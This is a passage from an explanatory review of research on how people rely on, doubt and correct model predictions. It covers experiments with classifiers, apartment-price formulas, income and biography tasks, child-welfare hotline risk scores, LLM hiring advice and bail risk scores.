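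In *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020), 175 adults compared the sizes of crowds and told similar animals apart in photographs, sometimes with a model's recommendation. Half the recommendations were wrong. Participants followed wrong ones even on tasks that people mostly got right by themselves, and even when they had information suggesting that the model was unsure. Videos about the model's training data, design, performance and individual predictions led participants to follow both right and wrong recommendations more.

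### Seeing the model make mistakes

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it forecasts better than people do. This effect, known as algorithm aversion, seems to conflict with the speed-dating experiments, where people followed the model more after learning that it had been wrong on four dates out of 20.

But Yin and colleagues showed participants only the model's total score beside their own lower one, not which predictions had been wrong, so no single mistake could make the model look bad. The type of choice may also matter. Tejeda and colleagues describe participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 study as preferring their own forecasts to the algorithm's, whereas Yin and colleagues' participants, who were judging speed dates, could accept some predictions and reject others. In a 2016 follow-up, Dietvorst and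 colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

The photograph experiments weaken the idea that seeing individual errors is enough to stop people from taking a classifier's advice. Participants saw the right answer after every photograph, so they repeatedly saw the classifier make mistakes. They still took its advice, and did so more often with the more accurate classifiers. They also saw their own mistakes, so they could compare the classifier's performance with theirs.

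### People who like to leave decisions to others

How much people rely on a model's output depends partly on the person. Mei and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and used a questionnaire to measure three habits: vigilance (searching carefully before deciding), hypervigilance (deciding in a rushed and anxious way), and buckpassing (leaving decisions to others).

Participants with unusually low buckpassing scores looked at ChatGPT's verdict on 25 per cent of statements, and those with unusually high scores looked at it on 33 per cent. Each additional point on the 12-point scale raised the odds of looking by about 6 per cent. When the researchers adjusted for age, education, knowledge of nutrition and opinion of AI, the estimate fell slightly and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). Participants with higher scores also reported relying on the AI more. Neither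 of the other habits had a detectable effect on how often participants looked.

Knowledge of the subject made more difference. People who rated their knowledge of nutrition as average had about 80 per cent higher odds of looking than people who rated it above average. These results concern whether people seek an output and how much they say they rely on it, so they may not apply to tasks where a prediction is already on the screen. A buckpasser who can't avoid seeing the label might follow it more than others, but the experiment didn't test that.

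### Inferring switches that nobody observed

Tejeda and colleagues also built a cognitive model that estimates how often people switch to the output when they never give a first answer. It estimates what each person would probably have answered without help, and attributes any further agreement with the output to the output's influence.

The first step estimates the probability θ that a given person would judge a given case correctly without help:

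log(θ / (1 − θ)) = *sa* − *d*

Here *a* is the person's ability, *d* is the difficulty of the case and *s* is how sharply the case separates able people from less able ones. If *a* and *s* are both 1 and *d* is 0.4, θ is about 65 per cent. In the model, a person who is wrong is equally likely to choose any of the incorrect labels.

The next step estimates whether the person would have felt low, medium or high confidence. It adds random noise to θ and compares the result with two cut-offs that differ from person to person.

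The last step concerns the advice. If the person's own answer matches the output, they keep it. If the two differ, they switch with probability α, which is the switch fraction the researchers would like to observe. With two possible labels, the probability that the person's final answer matches the output is:

- θ + (1 − θ)α when the output is right;
- (1 − θ) + θα when the output is wrong.

Rearranging the first expression gives α = (agreement − θ) / (1 − θ). The invented figures below show what information α adds to the agreement rate for three wines that a model labels correctly.

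| Wine | Right without the output | Agree when they see the output | Switching rate α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 95% | 0.5 |
| Hard | 60% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Moderate | 80% | 80% | 0 |

People agree with the output much more often on the easy wine than on the hard one, but they are equally ready to switch to it on both. Agreement is 80 per cent on both the hard and the moderate wine, although the output changed many answers on the hard wine and none on the moderate one.

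Estimating θ required some answers given without the classifier's output. Sixty participants each judged 256 photographs in four blocks. Each block had 48 photographs with the output and 16 without it. The photographs shown without the output varied between participants, so each photograph received about 15 unaided answers and about 45 aided ones.

The researchers let the switching rate, α, vary with the participant's confidence, the classifier's confidence and the classifier itself. Each participant worked with one classifier, so the researchers estimated 12 rates per person, one for each combination of three levels of the participant's confidence and four levels of the classifier's. Some combinations were rare, so they used the pattern across the group to make each person's estimates more stable.

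People switched most when they were unsure and the classifier was confident. They also switched more for the more accurate classifiers, although nobody had told them how accurate any of them were. As a check, another 75 people answered before seeing the output, so the researchers could count their switches directly. The same patterns appeared, though the rates differed somewhat.

### Would it work for a table?

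The photographs had 16 possible labels, which makes switching easier to infer than it would be for most tables. Suppose people agree with a wrong output 60 per cent of the time. With 16 labels, few of them would have picked that wrong label unaided, so nearly all the agreement must come from switching. If θ is 65 per cent, α is 0.59, and it barely changes if θ is 60 or 70 per cent. With two labels, everyone who errs unaided picks the model's wrong label. The same figures then give an α of 0.38, with a range of 0.33 to 0.43 if θ is between 60 and 70 per cent. A researcher using the wine data would need more unaided answers to be equally sure of α.

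The participants also had advantages. Tejeda and colleagues note that most people are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they have a good sense of when they are unsure. They also note that participants got feedback after every trial. A layperson judging a wine from its sulphate levels has no such expertise and may never learn the wine's true quality.

The model also assumes that people reach their own answer before they consider the output. If a prediction draws someone's attention to the features that support it, they may never form a separate answer. The estimated α would then include this influence, even though the person did not consciously decide to switch.

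### Later formal models

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) starts from a model of how people decide by themselves and represents AI assistance as a change to that process, so the model allows for an output to affect how people read a case. Its data come from a randomised experiment on diabetes prediction with three common types of AI assistance.

*Mix and Match* represents the population as a mixture of types, each with its own way of using AI assistance, instead of assuming a typical decision-maker. This would help with the earlier problem that an average α of 0.5 could describe either people who all switch half the time or a population split evenly between those who always switch and those who never do.

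Tejeda and colleagues left out how people's readiness to switch develops over time. *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making* represents this kind of change with a Markov model, in which a person's state on one case depends on their state on the previous one. It also objects to treating reliance purely as a weighing of benefits and drawbacks, since feelings such as trust may drive it. Boidot reanalyzed the photograph data with a new probabilistic model, arguing that the original table of switching rates needed refinement to explain some unexpected results.

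*When not to help* (2025) uses a simpler model to plan when an AI system should offer advice. In this model, a person who follows the advice is always right, and one who ignores it is right with probability θ, which depends on how familiar the situation is. If a person follows the advice with probability α, their accuracy is θ + (1 − θ)α, the same expression as for a correct output above. Because the advice is never wrong, the model has no expression for a wrong output, so it can describe under-reliance but not over-reliance.

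## How people notice that an output is wrong

A person who follows every output repeats all of the model's mistakes. To do better, they need a way to notice which outputs are wrong. Without an explanation, they can still compare the output with their own opinion, look for something odd in the row, or recall the kinds of cases the model has gotten wrong before.

### Grounds for doubt

A person needs to be very confident in their own prediction to justify overruling an accurate model. Suppose the wine model is right 79 per cent of the time for each type and labels a wine Type 2, while a person thinks it is Type 1. If their errors are independent, the person should overrule the model only if they are more than 79 per cent sure. Few laypeople could be that sure from five chemical values.

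People sometimes rely on their own knowledge of a familiar subject instead of the model's prediction. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) quotes a participant who was judging a truck driver's income. He knew something about the trade, thought that drivers hauling private goods earned well, and decided to "ignore the AI prediction".

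An odd combination of features can make people doubt a prediction even when they have no firm opinion about the right answer. A one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms is unusual whatever its price, and the model may have had few similar apartments to learn from. The model can still be right about an unusual row, so an odd combination only suggests that an error is more likely.

People usually need to experience a model's failures before they can form a belief about where it tends to fail. The participants in the CoAX wine experiment couldn't have formed such a belief, because they never learned a wine's true class.

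People who notice an error don't always know the correct answer. If there are only two possible labels and one is wrong, the other must be right, but someone who realises that a predicted price is too high still has to decide how far to lower it.

### Learning where a model fails

The error boundary separates the cases a model gets right from those it gets wrong. It differs from the decision boundary, which divides cases by the label the model gives them. A wine model might switch its prediction from Type 1 to Type 2 at 10.5 per cent alcohol, yet make most of its mistakes on vinegary wines, whatever their alcohol content.

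Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn an AI system's error boundary (which inputs it gets wrong) from feedback alone. Online workers played a game in which objects of different shapes, colours and sizes came along an assembly line, and an AI system called Marvin advised them whether each one was defective. Workers could accept Marvin's recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer without it. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only when Marvin was more than 80 per cent likely to be right.

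The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could not tell whether an object was defective by looking at it. They could earn a high score only by learning when the model, called Marvin, failed. They saw no explanations, so the study directly tests what people can learn about a model's errors from its outputs and their consequences.

On average, workers' choices came closer to the best possible ones as the game went on. Bansal and colleagues trace one worker's progress in a game where Marvin failed on every small circle and nothing else. The first failures she noticed were red, so she learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles but kept losing money by accepting its recommendations on small blue ones. She then learned to reject those too, made one more mistake on a small red circle, and finally learned to overrule Marvin on all small circles. Most of her mistakes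 came before round 45.

Some boundaries were harder to learn than others. Workers earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, than when it failed on one. They also generally earned less when objects had more visible features, because each failure then had more possible explanations. When Marvin failed on only one kind of object, workers scored higher if that kind was defined more specifically.

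The researchers also made Marvin's errors less regular. In some games, it failed on only 85 or 70 per cent of the objects inside the boundary and none outside it. The share of workers making the best choice still rose over time. In another version, Marvin failed on 85 per cent of the objects inside the boundary and 15 per cent outside, and that share stayed near half.

The payments may partly explain that last result. Outside the boundary, accepting earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16, or 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin never failed there. Workers lost very little by always pressing "compute", so they had less reason to learn the boundary. The researchers also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove people who weren't trying, which probably makes learning look easier than it is.

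Real tables are likely to resemble the irregular version, because two cases with nearly the same values can have different outcomes. Most people also have no button that gives the right answer. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper on human-AI teams, also examines how patterns of errors affect people's understanding, and notes that little earlier research had compared these patterns.

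People can also learn where a model tends to fail from someone who already knows. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023), participants in three experiments received descriptions of how an AI system performed on particular groups of cases. The descriptions could improve the joint performance of the person and the AI, but the benefit depended on how obvious the failures were without them and on whether people could correct an output they knew was wrong.

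### The apartment experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues studied odd combinations of features in four experiments with 3,800 American online workers, who priced New York apartments with a model's help. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and expected people who could see how the model worked to be better at catching its mistakes.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, and about a fifth of them had no model. The rest saw a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with its formula either visible or hidden. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers chose apartments for which the two versions gave the same price, rounded to the nearest $100,000, with one exception among the unusual apartments. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

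The two-feature formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

After ten practice apartments, participants judged ten ordinary apartments and two unusual ones without feedback, guessing the model's price for each before seeing it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report these averages for the ordinary apartments:

| Presentation | Error in anticipating the model | Departure from the model | Error in estimating the sale price |
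|---|---|---|---|
| Visible formula, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Visible formula, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Hidden formula, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Hidden formula, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short formula made the model's prices much easier to predict, but people who saw the long one predicted them less accurately than people who saw no formula. The model's prices for these apartments averaged about $1.2 million, and people who couldn't see inside the eight-feature model were typically off by about a fifth of that.

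Anticipating the model well didn't lead people to follow it more closely. The planned comparison, between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one, showed no reliable difference in departures. People in the first of these groups did say they were more confident in the model's prices, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they didn't act on it. (This difference in confidence was not reliable in the second experiment.)

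People were considerably more accurate with a model than without one, whichever presentation they saw. They would have been even more accurate if they had copied its prices, which were off by an average of only about $178,000 on the ten ordinary apartments.

The result was the opposite for the unusual apartments. The eleventh apartment had one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It sold for about $649,000, but the short formula predicted $1,190,000. People with a model were less accurate on this apartment than people without one. Among those with a model, people who saw the formula were less accurate than people who didn't.

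The researchers invented the twelfth apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model's displayed price was $1.5 million. The four groups with a model gave average estimates from $1.25 million to $1.48 million, and people who saw the formula stayed closer to the model's price (p = 0.003). This apartment has no true price, so "correcting" the model here means giving a lower estimate. The researchers were confident that the model had overpriced it, which is plausible for such a small apartment with three bathrooms.

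For the eleventh apartment, people who saw the formula were clearly less accurate, but they didn't follow the model detectably more closely. These results are hard to reconcile if estimates lie between the sale price and the model's price, because an estimate in that range that moves away from the sale price gets closer to the model's price by the same amount. Both results can hold only if many estimates fell outside that range. The twelfth apartment is therefore better evidence that seeing the formula made people stay close to a bad price.

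The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, to match typical American prices. The results were very similar. People who saw the short formula mispredicted the model's price by $12,000, compared with $20,000 to $26,000 in the other groups. When people estimated the sale price themselves, they differed from the model by an average of $14,000 to $16,000. Their estimates missed the actual sale price by $22,000 to $26,000 with a model and $31,000 without one. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who saw the formula again stayed closer to the model's price, so unfamiliarity with New York prices doesn't explain the first result.

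### Why people without the formula corrected more

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload is one reason people don't notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. A formula full of numbers may draw their attention away from the apartment.

The other explanation is anchoring on a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants' guesses at the model's price stayed on the screen while they made their own estimates. People who couldn't see the formula guessed too low for the unusual apartments, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout. This resembles the projection that Yang and colleagues describe. The low guesses gave people a lower starting point, which brought their final estimates closer to a sensible price even though they had predicted the model less accurately.

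The third experiment, with 1,000 participants, used a different order. People practised on three apartments without a model, then estimated the prices of all twelve test apartments before learning that there would be a model. They then returned to each apartment, saw their first estimate and the model's price, and gave a final estimate.

This time, seeing the formula made no detectable difference to how far people corrected the model's price for either unusual apartment (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85). Estimating first may have made people look at each row before the formula could distract them. It also meant they could anchor on their own first estimate instead of a guess at the model's price. But several other things changed between the experiments, so the comparison with the first is only suggestive. In particular, people no longer saw the model's prices for the practice apartments, so they began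 the test knowing nothing about how accurate the model was.

The third experiment also measured weight of advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues counted the size of each change in a person's prediction but ignored its direction, so moving away from the model also raised the weight. Their planned comparison again set the visible two-feature model against the hidden eight-feature one and found no reliable difference (p = 0.2). Those models differ in both visibility and number of features. A fuller analysis in the appendix separates the two factors and shows an effect of seeing the formula (p = 0.001). Together, the two results imply that people who saw the formula changed their predictions more.

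The effect of seeing the formula was inconsistent. On ordinary apartments, people who saw it departed from the model slightly more in the first experiment but seem to have departed slightly less in the third. Another group in the third experiment saw the hidden model's prices labelled "Human Expert", and the label made no detectable difference to how far people followed the prices.

In an earlier trial of the third experiment, participants judged one apartment at a time, giving a first estimate before seeing the model's price. Those with the short formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's prices. The researchers suspect that these participants had begun to price bathrooms and floor area as the model did. If so, they would find it harder to notice an error by the model, because their own estimates would contain the same error.

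The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation with 800 participants and the two-feature model. Participants did not guess the model's price or give a first estimate. Half saw a red message above each of the two unusual apartments, saying that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take this into account. One was the earlier three-bathroom apartment. The other had the same rooms in only 350 square feet, and the model still priced it at $1,140,000.

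Without the message, people who saw the formula again gave estimates closer to the model's excessive prices (p < 0.001 for both apartments). There was no guess on the screen, so anchoring on one can't fully explain the difference. With the message, people corrected the prices of both apartments more, and seeing the formula no longer had a reliable effect.

These results fit the overload explanation but don't prove it. The message pointed out the odd layout and also told people to act on it. Some participants may have noticed the three bathrooms unaided and assumed the model had allowed for them. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking people afterwards how many bathrooms the apartment had.

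The message also appeared only where the model's price was too high. A real warning system would flag unusual rows whether or not the model was wrong about them, and people might then make some good predictions worse. All four experiments used one neighbourhood and one kind of formula, and participants received a flat payment regardless of accuracy.

### Thinking aloud about incomes and biographies

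The apartment experiments measured how much people corrected the model's predictions, but not their reasoning. Chen and colleagues asked 26 people to explain their decisions as they made them. Most worked in technology or research, nearly three-quarters had a graduate degree, and 42 per cent considered themselves experts in machine learning or AI tools.

Half the participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, using nine features such as age, occupation and weekly hours. The other half read short online biographies and chose among five professions. The income model was right on 80.8 per cent of new cases and the biography model on 75.4 per cent, but the researchers deliberately included more errors, so the model was right on ten of the 16 cases each participant saw.

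Participants practised on five cases with feedback and then judged the 16 cases alone. They judged the same cases again with the model's prediction and an explanation, this time thinking aloud. For eight cases, the explanation was a feature attribution (or coloured words in a biography). For the other eight, it was the two most similar training cases, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each.

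Participants working alone were right on 61 per cent of incomes and 60 per cent of biographies. The table shows how often their final answers were right with each explanation, grouped by whether their first answer and the model's prediction were right.

| First answer and prediction | Incomes, attribution | Incomes, examples | Biographies, attribution | Biographies, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
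| Person right, model wrong | 6 of 14 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 17 | 15 of 20 |
| Both wrong | 1 of 25 | 6 of 21 | 2 of 22 | 4 of 19 |
| Both right | 44 of 48 | 47 of 47 | 45 of 47 | 41 of 41 |
| Person wrong, model right | 12 of 17 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 14 of 24 |
| All cases | 61% | 71% | 64% | 71% |

When shown attributions, participants often abandoned a right answer for the model's wrong one. This happened eight times with income predictions. In five of those cases, the participant admitted to having only a weak opinion and deferred to the model. In the other three, the participant agreed with the explanation after looking at only some of the features.

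Examples were more useful when the model was wrong, mainly because they sometimes showed its past mistakes. The model was wrong in 39 of the decisions about incomes. In 13 of these, it had also been wrong about both similar people shown as examples, and participants gave the right final answer in 11. In another 17, it had been right about both, and participants gave the right final answer in only three.

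Eleven participants preferred attributions, ten preferred examples, and five had no preference. Seven of the eleven who preferred attributions had been more accurate with examples. The five least accurate participants improved from 44 per cent alone to 53 per cent with examples, though this is a very small group.

The score of 71 per cent counts as complementary performance because the model was right on only 62.5 per cent of the chosen cases. But this result depends on the chosen cases including more model errors than usual. If the income model had been right at its usual rate, and participants had been as accurate on its right and wrong predictions as they were in the study, they would have scored about 81 per cent with examples, the same as the model alone. For biographies, they would have scored 76 per cent with examples, compared with 75 for the model. With attributions, they would have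 scored 73 per cent on both tasks, below either model.

The study also had no condition in which participants saw the model's output without attributions. On incomes that the model got wrong, accuracy fell from 14 of 39 when participants judged alone to 7 of 39 when they saw the output with attributions, but they might have followed the wrong predictions just as often without the attributions. Chen and colleagues treat their numbers as exploratory. Thinking aloud may have made people unusually careful, and judging the same cases twice may have strengthened their first opinions.

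### Which grounds need an explanation

Chen and colleagues describe three ways their participants came to overrule the model. The first was by having a strong opinion about the outcome, as with the participant who knew about truck drivers. People can form such an opinion without an explanation from the model, and an explanation can even interfere. Some participants said that coloured words made them skim a biography instead of reading it. The apartment experiments suggest the same, since people corrected the model more when they saw no formula.

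Participants also overruled the model when they disagreed with its reasons, for example if they thought an attribution gave too little weight to age. They could only do this when they were shown an explanation. Some rejected correct predictions over small disagreements about how much a feature should count. Someone who sees only the output can still question anything odd in the row, as people did with the three-bathroom apartment, but they have to guess whether the model accounted for it.

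The remaining route was a belief about the model's limitations, which only sometimes requires an explanation. Participants with experience of machine learning suspected models of being biased, ignoring context and handling rare cases badly. They could have held these beliefs without an explanation, though they often applied them to something they had learned from one, such as a large weight on sex. Evidence that a particular prediction was unreliable came mostly from the similar examples. A person without explanations could get some of the same evidence from feedback, as the workers did with Marvin, if they remembered the model's earlier mistakes and recognised a similar case.

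### When a wrong prediction looks ordinary

None of these grounds helps much when the model is wrong about a row that looks normal. Two of the ordinary test apartments in the experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show why.

| | Apartment 7 | Apartment 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrooms | 2 | 2 |
| Bathrooms | 1 | 1 |
| Square feet | 1,240 | 1,250 |
| Total rooms | 4.5 | 5 |
| Days on the market | 32 | 23 |
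| Maintenance fee | $1,370 | $1,480 |
| Miles to the subway | 0.081 | 0.089 |
| Miles to a school | 0.262 | 0.281 |
| Model's displayed price | $1,300,000 | $1,300,000 |
| Sale price | $999,000 | $1,550,000 |

The model's price was about $300,000 too high for apartment 7 and $250,000 too low for apartment 9. Neither apartment has an unusual layout. A strong opinion about apartments of this kind would apply equally to both, so someone who lowered their estimate for apartment 7 should also have lowered it for apartment 9, which would have made the error for apartment 9 worse. The two sale prices average about $1,275,000, so the model's price is close to the best single estimate for both.

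Knowing the error boundary wouldn't help much either, because no simple rule about these features is likely to separate the two apartments. The formula would show nearly the same calculation for each. A similar example could even mislead someone judging apartment 7. If the example were apartment 9, they would see that the model had priced apartment 9 too low, and might raise their estimate for apartment 7 when they should lower it.

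The averages from the first experiment suggest that people couldn't tell which ordinary apartments the model had mispriced. Across the four groups with a model, participants departed from its price by about $154,000 on average. If these departures had been random and normally distributed around the model's price, the model's actual errors on the ten apartments imply that people's average error would have been about $237,000. The real average across the four groups was also $237,000. Other patterns could produce the same figure, and people may have improved some estimates while worsening others, but overall their adjustments were no better than random ones of the same size.

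Ordinary errors were also hard to spot in Chen and colleagues' income task. Before seeing any predictions, participants were right 73 per cent of the time about people whose incomes the model predicted correctly, but only 41 per cent of the time about those it got wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, their first answer matched the model's mistake the other 59 per cent of the time. In those cases, the prediction they later saw agreed with them and gave them no reason for doubt.

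## Using knowledge that the table leaves out

Apartments 7 and 9 look almost the same in the table, but one sold for about $550,000 more. A buyer who had visited both might have known why. Perhaps the more expensive one had a view of the river. Knowledge outside the table means facts like this, which the person has and the model was never given.

Someone who knows about a house's view has information that no formula could extract from the table's columns. If they instead think the model counts bathrooms too heavily, they are working from the same columns as the model and have to weigh them better than a formula fitted to many past sales.

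### A remark on the telephone

Some American counties use a model to help decide which child-welfare hotline calls to investigate. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a tool in Colorado that scores each child from 1 to 20 on the risk of foster care placement within two years. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child protection services. The tool doesn't use the current call, because the text of new calls never reaches the servers that calculate the score.

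A child with a score of 15 has a 14 per cent chance of removal, or odds of 0.14/0.86, which is 0.163. Suppose a teacher calls about such a child and mentions that the grandmother who looked after him on weekdays died last month. Suppose also that, among children who score 15, callers mention a loss like this three times as often for those later removed as for the rest. By Bayes' rule:

new odds = 0.163 × 3 = 0.488

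This is a probability of 33 per cent, so the remark should more than double the worker's estimate. (The factor of three is invented.)

The factor has to come from children with the same score, because the score already reflects past reports. If the teacher had said instead that the family had been in trouble with the authorities for years, the remark might well be associated with higher risk among callers in general. But among children who score 15, it could be equally common in both groups, which would make the factor 1 and leave the risk at 14 per cent. A worker who tripled the odds anyway would be counting the same history twice.

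A worker might also raise the estimate because she thinks 15 is too low given three reports in a year. She is then reweighing features the model already has. The developers trained the model on about 500,000 past records, so she would need a good reason to think she can weigh those reports better than it does.

What a caller reports can also determine whether workers should investigate, without changing the risk of removal. Grimon and Mills give the example of a call about a child with a long history, and probably a high score, in which the caller describes something that isn't legally abuse or neglect. The workers shouldn't investigate that call, however accurate the score is.

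### When the hotline's scores were wrong

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a similar tool since 2016. The county's human services department says that call screeners use it alongside other information (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what the screeners did when a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Database queries had returned zeros in place of true values, so the calculation could leave out part of a family's history.

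Screeners saw a score from 1 to 20, with no explanation and none of the values used to calculate it. They also had information from the call and the county's records. The researchers later recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the law required screeners to send for investigation.

Screeners did more than follow the displayed score. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60 per cent for investigation when the score was too low, and about 30 per cent otherwise. Investigators then accepted more than half of the first group for services, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

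Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. A foster-care score of 18 or more flagged the call, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it. They sent 66 per cent of all flagged calls for investigation, and 57 per cent of the calls flagged by mistake. In a follow-up of the same name, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) used regression and found that screeners had a slight tendency to follow wrong scores when dismissing a call required approval.

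These results don't isolate the effect of knowledge outside the table. Screeners could look up the correct records, so they may have relied on the features the model should have received. They may also have relied on the call, and the data can't separate the effect of the records from that of the call.

A screener can catch an error without noticing that the score is wrong. One who never looked at the score, and judged each call from the records and the conversation, would also have investigated more of the underestimated cases. Screeners did respond to the tool, though. They investigated about 45 per cent of calls both before and after it was introduced, but among calls whose correct score would have triggered a flag, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

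### What screeners think the score contains

Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced workers on a child abuse hotline followed the tool's score more closely than senior workers, who had made these decisions before the tool existed. Senior workers were also far more likely to send a call for investigation, even after the researchers controlled for the score and other case details. Some of the difference in how closely the two groups followed the score may therefore reflect a lower threshold for investigating among senior workers. Departing from the score more often also doesn't mean that they did so on the right calls.

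The screeners in Allegheny County had learned to read the raw records without a score, so De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether new staff who have always worked with one would catch a fault like the one there.

People also need to know what information a model lacks before they can supply it. Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed hotline screeners. According to the summary in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2022), the screeners were unsure what information the model had, and only some realised that it had no information from the call.

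A screener who wrongly guesses that the model uses information from the call may take a low score to mean that the allegation isn't serious, when it may only mean that the family has little history with the agency.

### A randomised trial of the score

Grimon and Mills tested the Colorado tool on 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday to decide which calls to investigate. They could consult the tool's score for a random set of families. They knew the tool's inputs but received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low.

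Children whose teams had access to the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The overall rate of investigation didn't change, and teams with the score didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children. They seem to have chosen better among the calls in some other way.

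Judging by the teams' notes, workers seem to have talked more about matters the score didn't cover, such as family structure and recent changes at home, when the score was available. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the score, workers didn't have to search through a family's history and could give more attention to the current allegation. If so, a bare number helped people use their outside knowledge, even though the number didn't reflect that knowledge.

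The trial compared workers who had a score with workers who didn't. It couldn't let the algorithm decide alone, which would have been illegal and impractical. Grimon and Mills instead used statistical estimates to compare workers who had the score with the algorithm alone. They concluded that the workers would probably do better, but this conclusion depends on more assumptions than the finding that injuries fell.

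### Reminding people what the model lacks

If people don't know which facts a model is missing, designers could tell them. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 664 participants who predicted house prices in an unnamed American town. Everyone saw eight features of each house and the price a model predicted. The researchers had withheld three of the eight features from the model: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. This lowered what they call the model's accuracy from 81 to 70 per cent.

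Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the sale price of each, and then priced 12 more without feedback. One group received no prompts. A second group read a message at the start that listed the three features the model lacked. The third group read the same message and saw those features highlighted beside every house.

All three groups beat the model, by an average of about $17,800 per house. The margin was $17,500 without prompts, $15,600 with the initial message and $20,200 with constant reminders, but neither kind of prompt made a statistically reliable difference to overall accuracy. Participants had mostly found the useful features by themselves during practice, which is easier with eight features than with the hundreds available to a hotline screener.

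The reminders did change how people reached their answers. Participants who had spent a lot of time browsing homes online tended to rely less on the model, and one dismissed its prices because they were "missing information". With constant reminders, these participants' estimates much more closely fitted a combination of the model's price and the three missing features. One participant assumed the model's price was "taking an average stance" on the missing features and adjusted from there.

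The single message at the start slightly increased errors among less experienced participants, though this result was barely significant. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the message lowered people's trust in the model without helping them correct it.

The heating feature could have led people to count the same information twice. It predicts prices well by itself, but adding it to the model improved accuracy by less than one percentage point because the other features already contained most of that information. Participants mostly ignored it. This is only weak evidence that people avoid double counting, since 10 of the 12 practice houses had the same heating, which gave people little reason to notice it.

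### Reasoning that crowds out what people know

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether seeing an AI system's reasoning affects how well people use a fact the system lacks. Their 752 participants decided which job candidates to hire, with advice from a large language model. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit. A formula determined the right answers and gave fit the most weight. Each extra point of fit multiplied the odds that hiring was the right answer by about 4.5, compared with 2.7 for education and 3.3 for experience.

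The AI's input never included the rating for fit. Participants didn't see the rating for the first 20 candidates. For the next 20 they did, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Participants always gave their own answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, while the others also saw brief or extensive reasoning.

| What participants saw | Agreement with AI, without fit | Agreement with AI, with fit | Gain in accuracy from fit |
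|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Knowing the candidate's fit helped everyone, but it helped less when they saw the AI's reasoning. People who saw the reasoning also agreed with the AI more often than those who didn't, and this difference was larger when participants knew the fit, which the AI had no information about. The researchers call this crowding out. Participants had already committed to an answer, so the reasoning must have led some of them to abandon a judgement they had made knowing the fit.

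The effect is modest, since people who saw extensive reasoning kept more than four-fifths of the gain. Chen, Gao and Liang also report that reasoning made people slightly more accurate when they and the AI had the same information. That left them less room to improve, which may explain part of the difference. The reasoning was several paragraphs of fluent text, so a chart of feature attributions might not have the same effect.

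### Judges who overrule a risk score

The evidence from bail hearings is much less favourable to human judgement. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, judges received a report with two risk scores, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, and a recommendation to release or detain. They knew more about these scores than hotline workers usually do, because the report listed the factors behind them and the judges had received training on the scoring system. The report also included information the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and any concerns a pretrial officer had noted.

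Judges overruled 54 per cent of recommendations to detain and 12 per cent of recommendations to release. By law, they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be rearrested, so the researchers could assess the judges against a single goal.

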